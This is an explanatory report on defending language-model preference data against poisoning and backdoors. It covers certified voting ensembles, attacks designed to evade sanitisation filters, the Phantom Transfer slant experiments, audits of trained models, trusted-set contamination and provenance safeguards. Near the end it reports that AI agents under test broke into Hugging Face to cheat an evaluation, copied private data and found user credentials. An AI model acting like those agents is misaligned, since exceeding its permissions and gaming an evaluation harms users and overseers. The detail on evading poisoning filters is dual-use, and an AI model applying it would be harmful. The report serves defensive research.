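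They also tried choosing $K$ by checking which value brought the model closest to one trained on clean labels. For unanchored Trim-K, trimming nothing was best in eight of nine runs. Across all the methods, 21 of the 36 chosen values were below the true attack size, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. A developer under attack couldn't run this check because it requires the clean model.

### Guarantees that stop at log-linear models

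In a neural network, a flip shifts the gradient by

$$\beta\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

which still contains $\theta$. A pair that looks harmless before training may have a high impact score halfway through, so a ranking made at the start no longer limits what the attacker can do. The Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K guarantees all depend on the fixed shift, and none of them carries over to a full language model.

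Even in a log-linear model, limiting the gradient error limits the change in the model's behaviour only under further assumptions. If the gradient error is at most $\Delta$, the parameters end up at most $\Delta/\mu$ from where clean training would have taken them, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Yang and colleagues have to assume that training stays within a bounded region, because $\mu$ could otherwise approach zero. In the invented example, a $\Delta$ of 0.0024 and a $\mu$ of 0.001 would allow the parameters to move by 2.4 units. Anchoring raises $\mu$ but adds its own bias, as the "no attack" column shows.

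The experiments also included a small neural network, with a hidden layer of eight units on top of fixed features. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the error was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 for anchored DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for anchored Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced anchored Trim-K's error to 0.106. The pattern matches the log-linear results, but this network has 272 parameters, based on its published dimensions. In a language model with billions of parameters, recomputing the scores would require repeatedly computing a very large gradient for every pair.

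rDPO's corrected loss equals the clean loss on average for any model, as long as the flips are random and the developer knows their rate. The proof that the trained model approaches the best one as data grows holds only for log-linear models. For neural networks, there is a remaining error that doesn't shrink with more data. Dr. DPO comes with a bound on the training loss under a reweighted dataset, but this doesn't limit how far a given number of deliberately chosen flips can move the model. The evidence for CompassDPO is experimental.

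### Training many models and taking a vote

One kind of guarantee doesn't depend on the type of model. The developer splits the dataset into separate groups, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every decision. A fixed rule assigns each pair to a group using only the text of the prompt and the two answers, so flipping a label can't move the pair to another group. Each flipped or injected pair can therefore change only one model's vote. An edited pair can change two votes, because the edit may move it from one group to another.

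Suppose 100 reward models vote on which of two answers is better, and A wins by 80 to 20. An attacker who changes 29 votes gets the result down to 51 to 49, and A still wins. The developer can therefore certify that no set of 29 flips, anywhere in the dataset, would have changed this decision. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the decision is safe from $t$ flips whenever

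$$2t < n_1 - n_2$$

The argument holds regardless of how the attacker chose the pairs, how much they know about the defence or how the models work internally. But it requires training to be repeatable, so that a model whose group hasn't changed casts the same vote.

The certificate covers one decision at a time. It guarantees that tampering didn't change the decision, but the decision may still be wrong. If most annotators share a mistaken belief about a drug, for example, the models may all give the same wrong answer. The certificate also covers only the data that the developer split up. If all the models start from the same pretrained model and someone has already planted a backdoor in it, they may all have the backdoor.

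For language models, the main obstacle is the number of models a developer would have to train. Certifying a decision against 250 tampered examples, the number that created a backdoor at every model size in the pretraining experiments, would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Each would see about a five-hundredth of the data. Roughly three quarters of them would get none of the 150 pairs about ibuprofen, so their votes on that subject would be close to guesses and the winning margin would be too small to certify much. The protection is weakest on rare subjects, which are also the easiest to attack.

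Voting on free text is awkward too, because two models rarely write the same answer. They could vote on each successive word, but then every word needs its own certificate, and the attacker can concentrate on the closest vote. Voting suits reward models better, since they only choose between two answers, and training 501 small models on top of one fixed encoder would be practical. The language model trained on their votes still wouldn't have a certificate of its own, because its training depends on thousands of votes and some of them will be close.

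A developer can also group the data by annotator instead of by pair, so that all the labels from one account go to the same model. The certificate is then stated in terms of tampered accounts rather than tampered labels. Someone who flips 300 labels from a single account can change only one model's vote, but with 300 accounts they could change up to 300 votes.

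## What can no method that looks only at the data settle?

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two ibuprofen answers, and 60 prefer the one with the warning while 40 prefer the one without it. The 40 may be working for an attacker, or the 60 may be, or everyone may be honest, because people disagree about how useful such warnings are. The votes are the same in all three cases, so a method that reads only the votes must give the same verdict each time, and it can be right in at most one of them.

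If the 40 who oppose the warning are lying, the clean data would show unanimous support for it. If the 60 who support it are lying, the clean data would show unanimous opposition. If nobody is lying, the 60–40 split is the correct record, and any "cleaning" would damage it.

Bayes' rule shows why more votes don't help. Let $H_{40}$ be the hypothesis that the 40 are lying, $H_{60}$ the hypothesis that the 60 are, and $D$ the recorded votes. Then

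$$\frac{P(H_{40} \mid D)}{P(H_{60} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_{40})}{P(D \mid H_{60})} \cdot \frac{P(H_{40})}{P(H_{60})}$$

Both hypotheses predict exactly these votes, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds after seeing the votes equal the odds before. A split of 6,000 to 4,000 would also leave the odds unchanged.

Most people would still bet on the majority, and they would usually be right, because 60 accounts are harder to control than 40. But the votes don't show how hard the accounts are to control. On an open voting site, an attacker might need only a few minutes to get the extra 20. If the developer drew the 100 people at random from a large workforce and knew that at most 1 percent of it was hostile, even 40 liars would be extremely unlikely, and honest disagreement would be the best explanation.

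Comparing annotators across many items can't by itself show which ones are honest. In Ma and Olshevsky's method, the chance-corrected agreement between two annotators is the product of their skills, $s_i s_j$. Reversing the sign of every annotator's skill leaves every product the same, since $(-s_i)(-s_j) = s_i s_j$. The labels therefore fit a world of mostly honest annotators exactly as well as one in which the honest annotators and the liars are swapped. Choosing between the two requires assuming that annotators are, on balance, better than guessing.

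Dawid and Skene's method has the same mirror-image solution, which is why Passonneau and Carpenter warn that it fails when too many annotators are adversarial. In the earlier example, it recovered every label even though two of the five annotators always voted wrong. If three collude in this way, the majority vote it starts from is wrong on every item, and the method ends up estimating that the colluders are always right and the two honest annotators are right only 20 percent of the time.

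An attacker can concentrate on one subject even when most of the dataset is honest, so the assumption of an honest majority has to hold separately for every subject that matters. The certificates from voting models also depend on a limit on the number of tampered examples, and that limit can't be determined from the dataset.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

Backdoors raise a similar difficulty. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a feature already in the data. A feature here is any property an example either has or lacks, such as whether a picture contains a hat.

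Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if it contained a hat. Yet each altered picture showed a correctly labelled cat wearing a hat, which could easily occur in a dataset nobody had tampered with.

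Some triggers work without any tampering. Adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers have the same effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. An attacker could exploit either. A filter that deleted every picture with antlers would also delete pictures the classifier needs to learn to recognise deer.

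The same problem arises in preference data. If answers that recommend asking a pharmacist nearly always win, annotators may rightly value the advice, or a pharmacy chain may have paid some of them. The labels could be the same either way, so the data alone may not show which happened.

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples and don't prove it as a theorem. It also matters most for triggers that could plausibly occur in honest data. A meaningless word that appears only in front of harmful answers is much easier to recognise, but only because the person reading it knows what normal text looks like. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what each one takes for granted:

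| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| A model's activations separate poisoned examples from clean ones | The attacker designs the poison to overlap with clean data |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | The trigger is something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Everything important appears in more clean examples than the attacker can tamper with | The model has to learn from rare examples |

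The last is the assumption behind the voting models described earlier, which is why they protect rare subjects least.

Their own defence assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be how confidently a model gives the recorded label to examples with some feature, averaged over models that had exactly $k$ such examples in their training data. The strength of the feature is

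$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or how much one more example adds. A working backdoor has to be strong somewhere, because $g$ must climb from a low value without poisoned examples to a high one with all of them. A weaker backdoor than some natural feature would also give an attacker little reason to plant it, since the natural one would work better.

To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small classifiers for each attack, each on a random part of CIFAR-10. They then removed the highest-scoring 10 percent of pictures, or 20 percent for one attack. In all eight tests, accuracy on pictures with the trigger recovered from as low as 11 percent to between 83 and 85 percent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2 to 3 points.

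In one test, however, the assumption failed at first. The attack had poisoned 5 percent of the pictures, so a random half of the dataset already contained more than enough for the attack to work. Adding another poisoned picture made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on smaller parts of the data, but they had diagnosed the problem by checking the scores against the pictures they knew to be poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do.

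A rival method, which assumes that poison doesn't help on clean data, did slightly better on six of the eight attacks. On another attack, which kept the labels correct, the rival restored accuracy to only 71 percent, compared with 85 percent for the method based on strength. Each method did well where its assumption held. The strength method always removes its highest-scoring examples, so on an untampered dataset it would delete the evidence for some strong and probably useful natural feature.

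A developer can partly avoid the problem by not asking who put a pattern in the data. A hat shouldn't make a model more likely to label a picture as a cat, whoever is responsible for the link, so the developer can remove that link without proving an attack. This works when the developer has a clear idea of how the model should behave. It doesn't help with the 60–40 split over medical warnings, because the developer was relying on the labels to learn which behaviour was wanted.

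### Attackers who plan for the filter

An attacker can also work around an assumption. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this on five anomaly filters. Two flagged points by their distance from the average of a class, one by high training loss, one by distance from their nearest neighbours, and one by poor fit to the main directions of variation. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5 percent of every class before training.

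None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters. They then designed new attacks that had to work against whichever of the five filters the defender chose. Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 percent, and that of a film review classifier from 12 to 29 percent. The attacks coordinated the poisoned points so that each could look normal. For example, a filter that flags isolated points won't flag poisoned points that are close together.

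Such filters can still be useful, but how well they work depends partly on the data. On a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, the attacks barely raised the error, and earlier work had proved that two of the filters limit the damage any small attack can do there. This is probably because the two digits are easy to tell apart, which limits the harm an attacker can do.

Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker unusual advantages by letting it see the clean training data, the test data and the details of training. When the defender trained in a way the attacker hadn't expected, the loss filter prevented much of the damage. Keeping training details secret may therefore help against outsiders, though not against an insider. A person could also have noticed something the filters missed, because the poisoned emails and reviews existed only as word counts, which might not correspond to any readable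 text.

All the classifiers were linear, and the attacks aimed to raise the overall error, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. The comparison with earlier attacks is more useful, because it shows that a filter's record against attackers who ignored it is weak evidence of how well it will work against one who has studied it.

One result also complicates the case for anchoring, the penalty that helped most against targeted label flips. Strengthening a related penalty, on large parameters, generally made the spam classifier more vulnerable when the defender filtered by distance. Koh and colleagues explain that the constrained model couldn't fit both the clean and the poisoned points, so it fit the clean ones less well.

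### A slant across ordinary answers

No check that judges examples one at a time can detect tampering that shows only in the pattern across many of them. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, since revised), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested a range of defences against tampering that is very hard to see. They fine-tuned language models on instruction data with a faint slant spread across otherwise ordinary answers, meant to make the models favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

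Their four main filters were two word counters and two language-model judges. The basic version of each had no information about the attack, and the other version, which they call an oracle, had a description of it. None of the four flagged more than 5.8 percent of the poisoned examples for any target. On a clean dataset, the basic word counter flagged 3.6 percent of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8 percent, a higher rate than on poisoned examples. A flag from either basic filter was therefore almost no evidence of tampering.

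The filters did work against some attacks. Both basic filters caught every example of a standard backdoor with a fixed trigger word. The oracle judge caught every example of four other attacks, including two that hid information in innocent-looking replies, with almost no false alarms. The oracle word filter caught every example of one of those attacks but none of another.

Draganov and colleagues also tried several defences that don't rely on reading each example for signs of the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, mentioned the target after training on data treated with two of these defences.

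| Target | No defence | Every example paraphrased | Classifier trained on real poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 52% | 36% |

The classifier was trained on poisoned examples for these same four targets, which no real defender would have. It stopped only the Stalin attack, although it halved the mentions of Catholicism. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and two other filters that look for unusual representations stopped none of the attacks.

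Paraphrasing didn't make the data safe, but it helped more than Draganov and colleagues suggest. It cut the mentions by more than half for three of the four targets. They call the reductions from even their strongest defences marginal, but a fall from 78 to 24 percent is not marginal. For the larger GPT-4.1, the average fell from 57 to 39 percent. The rise for the United Kingdom may be chance, since each figure seems to come from only about 50 questions.

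The main datasets also contained only poisoned examples, which makes the results after filtering hard to interpret. Suppose a filter that detects 90 percent of poisoned examples is applied to 10,000 examples, all of them poisoned. The 1,000 that remain are still all poisoned. If half of the 10,000 had been clean and the filter had a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it would have left 500 poisoned examples and 4,750 clean ones, reducing the poisoned share from 50 percent to under 10 percent. An attack that survives filtering in a wholly poisoned dataset might therefore not survive it in a mixed one. The detection rates don't have this problem, so they are the stronger evidence that these filters failed.

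The attack's strength depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000, both of which are 40% poisoned. This fits the explanation suggested earlier, since every clean answer counteracts a general slant. An outsider who contributes a few hundred examples to a large dataset probably couldn't use this attack, but a contractor who writes most of the example answers might be able to, as might someone who publishes a dataset that others adopt whole.

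The strength of the effect also varied widely across the 30 public figures tested, so an attacker couldn't be sure in advance that a particular target would work. The effect appeared for more of the figures in larger models.

Nobody tested whether human reviewers could find the slant. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they acknowledge that this isn't a formal test. They write in their summary that you "cannot filter it out" even if you know exactly how the poison got there. Their experiments show only that the filters they tried failed, so a better filter might still work.

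Even if a filter finds a slant, the text alone may not be enough to establish that somebody planted it, because slants can also arise naturally. A contractor whose writers are mostly British, for example, might supply answers with a faint British slant without intending to.

### Questioning the trained model

If the data looks ordinary, a developer can still train on it and examine the resulting model. Draganov and colleagues tried this with models slanted towards Reagan. In their simplest and most successful audit, they asked each model four direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong. They repeated the audit on models from a triggered version of the attack. These models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan.

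| Verdict of the judge | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 | Untampered Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slant: something is off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Simple slant: identified as steering | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Triggered slant: something is off | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Triggered slant: identified as a backdoor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Audits that asked the models direct questions flagged every simple case, and no data filter came close to that. But the judge seldom identified the problem, and for any model it mentioned Reagan in at most 40 percent of the audits. A developer would know that something might be wrong but not what to look for in the data.

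The gap between 100 and 30 percent may also overstate how well the audit works. The only untampered model in the comparison was Gemma 3, so nobody knows how often the judge would have flagged an untampered GPT-4.1. In the published instructions, the model under audit is Gemma. If the judge received those instructions for every model, GPT-4.1 could have looked suspicious merely for naming OpenAI when asked about its loyalty. The judge flagged the untampered model in 30 percent of one set of audits and 10 percent of the other, so differences of 20 points probably mean little.

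The audit was much weaker on the triggered version. None of the four questions contained the trigger, so the models were unlikely to reveal anything, and only Gemma 3 stood out. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another, barely separated tampered from untampered models on either version. For the simple slant, Petri's default setting scored the tampered models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the untampered one 6.4.

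An audit shows the effect of the data, which is an improvement over reading the examples. It doesn't show who caused that effect, and the judge's standard for what counts as "off" must come from outside the dataset.

### Who checks the trusted set?

A trusted set may break the symmetry because somebody has verified it. In the opening example, ten annotators known to be honest could reveal a great deal about the other 90. The defense then depends on the trusted set, where a small amount of tampering can do far more damage than in the rest of the data.

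In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) studied five defences for image classifiers, all of which rely on a small set of clean examples. The researchers put poisoned or wrongly labelled examples into that set and measured the damage to the defences.

| Defence and what it does | Bad examples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set | Without the defence, or by guessing |
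|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisoned pictures caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: recognising backdoored models (AUROC) | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse: backdoor success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: backdoor success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

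According to the paper's summary, all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1 percent of the set poisoned, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim. The results don't support it for all five. Only I-BAU was tested below 1 percent. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1 percent, Neural Cleanse didn't fail until 3 percent, and MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit with 20 percent of its trusted labels wrong. Some defences are extremely fragile while others tolerate a fair amount of contamination, so a developer should find out which kind it is using.

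Careful inspection may not make a dataset clean enough for the fragile methods. Zeng and colleagues had professional annotators inspect sets of 1,000 pictures, 100 of them tampered with. When the tampering consisted of flipped labels, the annotators caught about 92 percent of it and wrongly rejected about 9 percent of the clean pictures. At those rates, roughly 8 tampered pictures and 818 clean ones would pass, leaving the verified set about 1 percent poisoned, which was enough to disable the frequency detector. Inspectors mostly missed pictures that were altered but correctly labelled, so a set containing those would remain almost as contaminated as before.

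Preference pairs are probably harder to verify than pictures, because an expert who disagrees with a label may hold a different view. If 27 percent of honest people dislike the ibuprofen warning but every expert who checks the trusted set approves of it, honest dissent will look like tampering when the developer compares the data with that set. The developer therefore has to trust the experts' values as well as their honesty.

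Zeng and colleagues propose to select the trusted set automatically. Their method, Meta-Sift, looks for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other:

$$\max_{B} \sum_{z \notin B} L(\theta_B, z), \qquad \theta_B = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z), \qquad |B| \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,|D|$$

Here $D$ is the whole dataset, $B$ is the part to keep, $L$ is the loss, $\theta_B$ is a model trained on $B$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of the data that might be poisoned. A model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones. Trying every way to divide $D$ is impossible, so a small second network learns a weight for each example, and the method keeps the examples with the highest weights.

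Zeng and colleagues report that the method selected completely clean sets under a wide range of attacks on image data. But a model trained only on poisoned examples would also do badly on clean ones, so the first two parts of the formula can't determine which side of the division is clean. The last part does so by requiring $B$ to be the larger side when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, which is the honest-majority assumption again. The method also assumes that poisoned examples differ enough from clean ones to cause a high loss, which may not hold for a slant as faint as the one in *Phantom Transfer*.

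A random selection from the suspect dataset can also include tampered examples. If one example in a thousand is tampered with, a random set of 100 is clean about 90 percent of the time, but a set of 1,000 is clean only 37 percent of the time. Even a tiny set is unsafe on a subject the attacker has targeted. After the attack that flipped 100 of the 150 ibuprofen labels, three of those pairs chosen at random would all have unflipped labels less than 4 percent of the time.

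A trusted set is still worth having, because several experts can write and cross-check a hundred preference pairs without using the suspect data, while no team can verify a million. Those hundred pairs then become an obvious target, since one bad example may be enough to disable the filter that protects the rest of the data.

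## Which safeguards have to come from outside the dataset?

If a developer can't tell from the labels whether 40 of 100 annotators are lying, they may find out from records of who the annotators are, when they signed up and whether anyone changed their labels afterwards. Useful safeguards either create such records or limit who can alter the data, but none can prove that a label is honest.

Much of the official advice appears in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, but most of it also applies to developers.

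### Vetted sources and annotators

Vetting comes first because the later safeguards protect whatever the sources supply, good or bad. For annotators, it means confirming that each account belongs to one real person, for instance with an identity document and a bank account that nobody else uses. This makes opening accounts in bulk expensive, and an attacker needs more accounts if the developer also limits how much each one can do. If no account may label more than five of the 150 ibuprofen pairs, an attacker needs at least 20 accounts to flip 100 pairs.

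Vetting doesn't stop an approved annotator from taking a bribe, or a thief from using the annotator's password, so developers still need to include questions whose answers they already know on the subjects they worry about. Where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic, they can reward correct answers directly and avoid preference labels, an option Sanderson and colleagues raise.

For outside datasets, the NSA guidance recommends authoritative sources and a formal certificate from the supplier that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. The certificate covers only tampering the supplier has found. For text and pictures gathered from the open web, the guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. The Pravda network would pass a simple version of that test because it had at least 193 sites copying the same material, so a developer has to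 count independent publishers, which requires finding out who runs the sites.

### Frozen copies and hashes

After accepting a dataset, a developer can save a fixed copy and compute its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Reversing a single label produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The developer computes the hash again just before training, and if it differs, the file has changed.

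A hash reveals changes that a hosting platform, an insider or a thief makes after approval, provided they can't also replace the stored hash. It also helps with datasets that are only lists of web addresses, because anyone can buy an expired domain and put new content at the listed address. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough domains for effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and sometimes only $60. If the list includes a hash of each original item, people who download the data can discard any item that has changed. They will also lose pages that changed for innocent reasons, such as updated medical advice.

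A hash proves that data hasn't changed since it was hashed, but the data may have been tampered with before then. If an annotator reverses the ibuprofen label on Monday and the developer freezes the dataset on Tuesday, the dataset will pass every later hash check with the reversed label in it. Attackers can also time their changes to land just before a freeze. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so a malicious edit made shortly beforehand can enter the copy before anyone corrects it. The guidance recommends saving the pages in random order or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them, though it adds that reviewers may still miss subtle changes.

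For preference data, the hash should cover the prompt, both answers, the label, the weight and the training order. Souly and colleagues found that the order in which a model trains on poisoned examples affects how well it learns them, so an insider could strengthen an attack without altering any example. The developer can use separate hashes for each example to find which one changed, and a hash of the full list to detect missing examples.

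### Signed changes and divided duties

Alignment data also changes for good reasons, as when a second annotator corrects a mistake. A digital signature ties each change to whoever holds a particular secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Under the NSA guidance, developers should sign the original data, and each person who revises it should sign the revision. The guidance explicitly covers data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The signatures go into a log that people can add to but not rewrite. If the database fails its check when a training run begins, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

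These measures prevent anonymous edits and make changes hard to hide. They don't stop an authorised annotator from signing a false label, and anyone who steals a key can sign as its owner.

The log must record deletions as well as edits. Otherwise an insider could write a screening rule that removes most honest pairs on a subject, and the surviving records would all still have valid signatures. The guidance's advice not to store suspicious data is unhelpful here, because quarantining flagged examples on a system that no training run can read preserves evidence that could lead to the rest of the attack.

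Dividing duties means no single person can collect, screen and release the same data. A contractor that supplies labels doesn't grade them, and the person who writes a filter doesn't approve what it deletes. This stops a lone insider or someone with one stolen password, but not two insiders working together.

A second approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If a change adds 10,000 pairs and 20 of them have been tampered with, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has only a 33 percent chance of seeing a tampered pair, and may not recognise it.

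### A trusted set from a separate channel

A trusted set is most useful when it shares no annotators, contractor or storage with the main dataset, because one attacker is then unlikely to reach both. It can reveal tampering on any subject it covers, but it doesn't prevent tampering.

In the ibuprofen example, 73 percent of honest annotators prefer the answer with the warning, so about 110 of the 150 labels should favour it. If an attacker flips 100 of those, only about 10 still will. In a trusted set of 20 separately collected labels, about 15 would favour the warning, so the difference would be obvious. A smaller attack is harder to detect. If the attacker only lowers support from 73 to 63 percent, even an enormous trusted set would reveal the change at 95 percent confidence only about four times in five, because 150 honest labels also vary by chance.

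A difference in values can look like tampering, so the trusted annotators should come from the same mix of people as the main workforce, unless the developer has decided that experts should settle the question.

### Keeping the filters secret

An attacker who knows how a filter works can keep revising tampered examples until they pass. For this reason, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note its author calls rough, suggests that companies restrict information about their filtering algorithms.

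Learning which examples a filter rejects can help an attacker as much as reading its code. Suppose a filter independently catches each version an attacker tries with 95 percent probability. An attacker who makes 60 attempts and learns which ones succeed has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. Developers can slow this down by not telling contributors which individual examples they rejected.

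Keeping a filter secret doesn't protect against the insiders who run it. It also doesn't help against tampering that gets past the filter without being designed to evade it, such as the sensible-looking maths exchanges that Furukawa and Oprea's language-model judge failed to flag. A secret filter is also hard for outside researchers to check. A developer should therefore measure how well its filters work against an attacker who knows how they work, and count any benefit from secrecy as extra protection.

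### When someone else runs the training

Some developers send their data to an outside platform for training. The platform can alter the data after all the checks have finished, and the developer's own copy will still match its hash.

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) simulated a platform that secretly reverses labels on chosen subjects. In their test, a customer wanted a model to produce less hate speech, and the platform reversed labels on pairs that contained it. With a quarter of those pairs reversed, accuracy fell from 65.7 to 63.7 percent for one small reward model and from 66.7 to 65.6 percent for another. With all of them reversed, the second model still scored 63.4 percent.

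A customer would probably not notice a drop of one or two points in the reward model's test score. On 2,000 test pairs, chance alone typically moves the score by about one point, and the customer has no untampered model to compare with. A separate score for each sensitive subject would be more informative, because if the platform had reversed every label on a subject, the reward model should get most held-out pairs on that subject wrong. The customer must not send those held-out pairs to the platform.

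This check fails if the customer doesn't think of the right subject, and it wouldn't reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Training on machines the developer controls gives stronger protection. But Entezami and Naseh also consider an attacker who tampers with an open-source training tool, which developers would then run on their own machines. Developers therefore need to vet the training code, freeze its version and hash it, just as they need to for the data.

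The NSA guidance recommends secure enclaves, isolated areas of a computer that protect data while programs process it. These could keep the machine's owner from interfering, but they don't help if the training program inside contains the malicious code.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hosting sites have similar power over the datasets they store. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the industry. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that users publish on the site). When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the breach had affected partner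 or customer data.

OpenAI's later technical report describes agents publishing their own datasets on Hugging Face and using a public dataset repository to store private data they had copied. These uses of the site were unauthorised, but they differ from altering examples that other developers train on. The motive seems to have been unrelated to poisoning. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation the agents were taking.

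OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. An attacker with those credentials and a different aim could probably have done more harm by changing data that the users had published. Developers who recorded hashes before the breach can check for such changes themselves, but those who first downloaded a dataset afterwards would need an older copy from someone else.

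The breach also shows how an outside contributor can gain an insider's access. Hugging Face traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset that ran code when the company's systems processed it. Developers should therefore open unfamiliar datasets on isolated machines that hold no passwords and can't write to approved data.

### Testing the pipeline with planted examples

The NSA guidance is least specific about filtering. It recommends anomaly detection, which often performed poorly in the tests described earlier, and acknowledges that prescribing precise methods for filtering web-scale data is currently impractical. Two of its other suggestions could mislead a developer. One is to outnumber poisoned examples by adding slight variations of existing ones. That works only if the developer varies examples known to be clean, since varying the whole dataset multiplies the poisoned examples too. The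 other is to treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as a likelier sign of an attack than gradual ones, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

The guidance also says that, ideally, suppliers should provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. A developer can get such evidence by planting tampered examples in its own pipeline. A tester from outside the filtering team creates the examples, stores a signed list of their hashes and mixes them into incoming data. The tester hides the list from the people and programs doing the screening, then counts how many planted examples got through and removes them before training. A second person should confirm the list in advance, or an insider could later pass off real tampering as part of the test.

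Suppose the pipeline catches all 60 planted examples. That doesn't show that it never misses any. The highest miss rate $m$ still consistent with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce $n$ catches in a row 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the pipeline misses none of $n = 60$ planted examples, the upper limit $m$ on its miss rate is 4.9 percent. If it misses one, the limit rises to 7.7 percent. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes 299 planted examples with none missed, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

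A miss rate of 4.9 percent may be too high. If an attacker plants 1,000 examples, about 49 would get through, more than twice the 20 that were enough in one of the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The calculation also assumes that the 60 examples are independent tests. If the testers thought of six kinds of tampering and made ten examples of each, a filter that recognises one kind will tend to catch all ten examples of it. In the extreme case, the developer has only six independent results, and the filter could still miss up to 39 percent of such kinds. Even that limit applies only to tampering like the kinds the testers think of, and an attacker may think of others.

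Letting the testers adapt to the defence makes the test more realistic. Forethought proposes that the defenders settle on their filters and audits before the testers try to get past them. If the testers fail, they get more power, such as the ability to insert large amounts of data at any stage, try repeatedly against the defences, or examine the model partway through training. When an attack succeeds, the testers keep it unchanged while the defenders look for a countermeasure. If the defenders can't find one, they get a new safeguard, such as better records of where data came from or secrecy about the filters.

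Each round needs new planted examples. If the developer adjusts a filter until it catches the 60 it missed last time, catching them again provides almost no evidence about the next attack.

### Forethought's three cases

Forethought focuses mainly on secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group. It expects these to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty to later models. It distinguishes three cases by how well a company protects its training and its finished models.

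| Case | Audits the trained model | Prevents swaps of the deployed model | Tracks all training data | Suggested share of new research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | about 40% |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | about 55% |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No | about 5% |

Under Plan C, an attacker can replace the audited model with another one or change the instructions that the deployed model receives, which is probably easier than poisoning the data. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were in this position. The remedy is ordinary security rather than better machine learning. For example, a company can hash and sign the audited model and its instructions, then check that every server runs exactly those versions.

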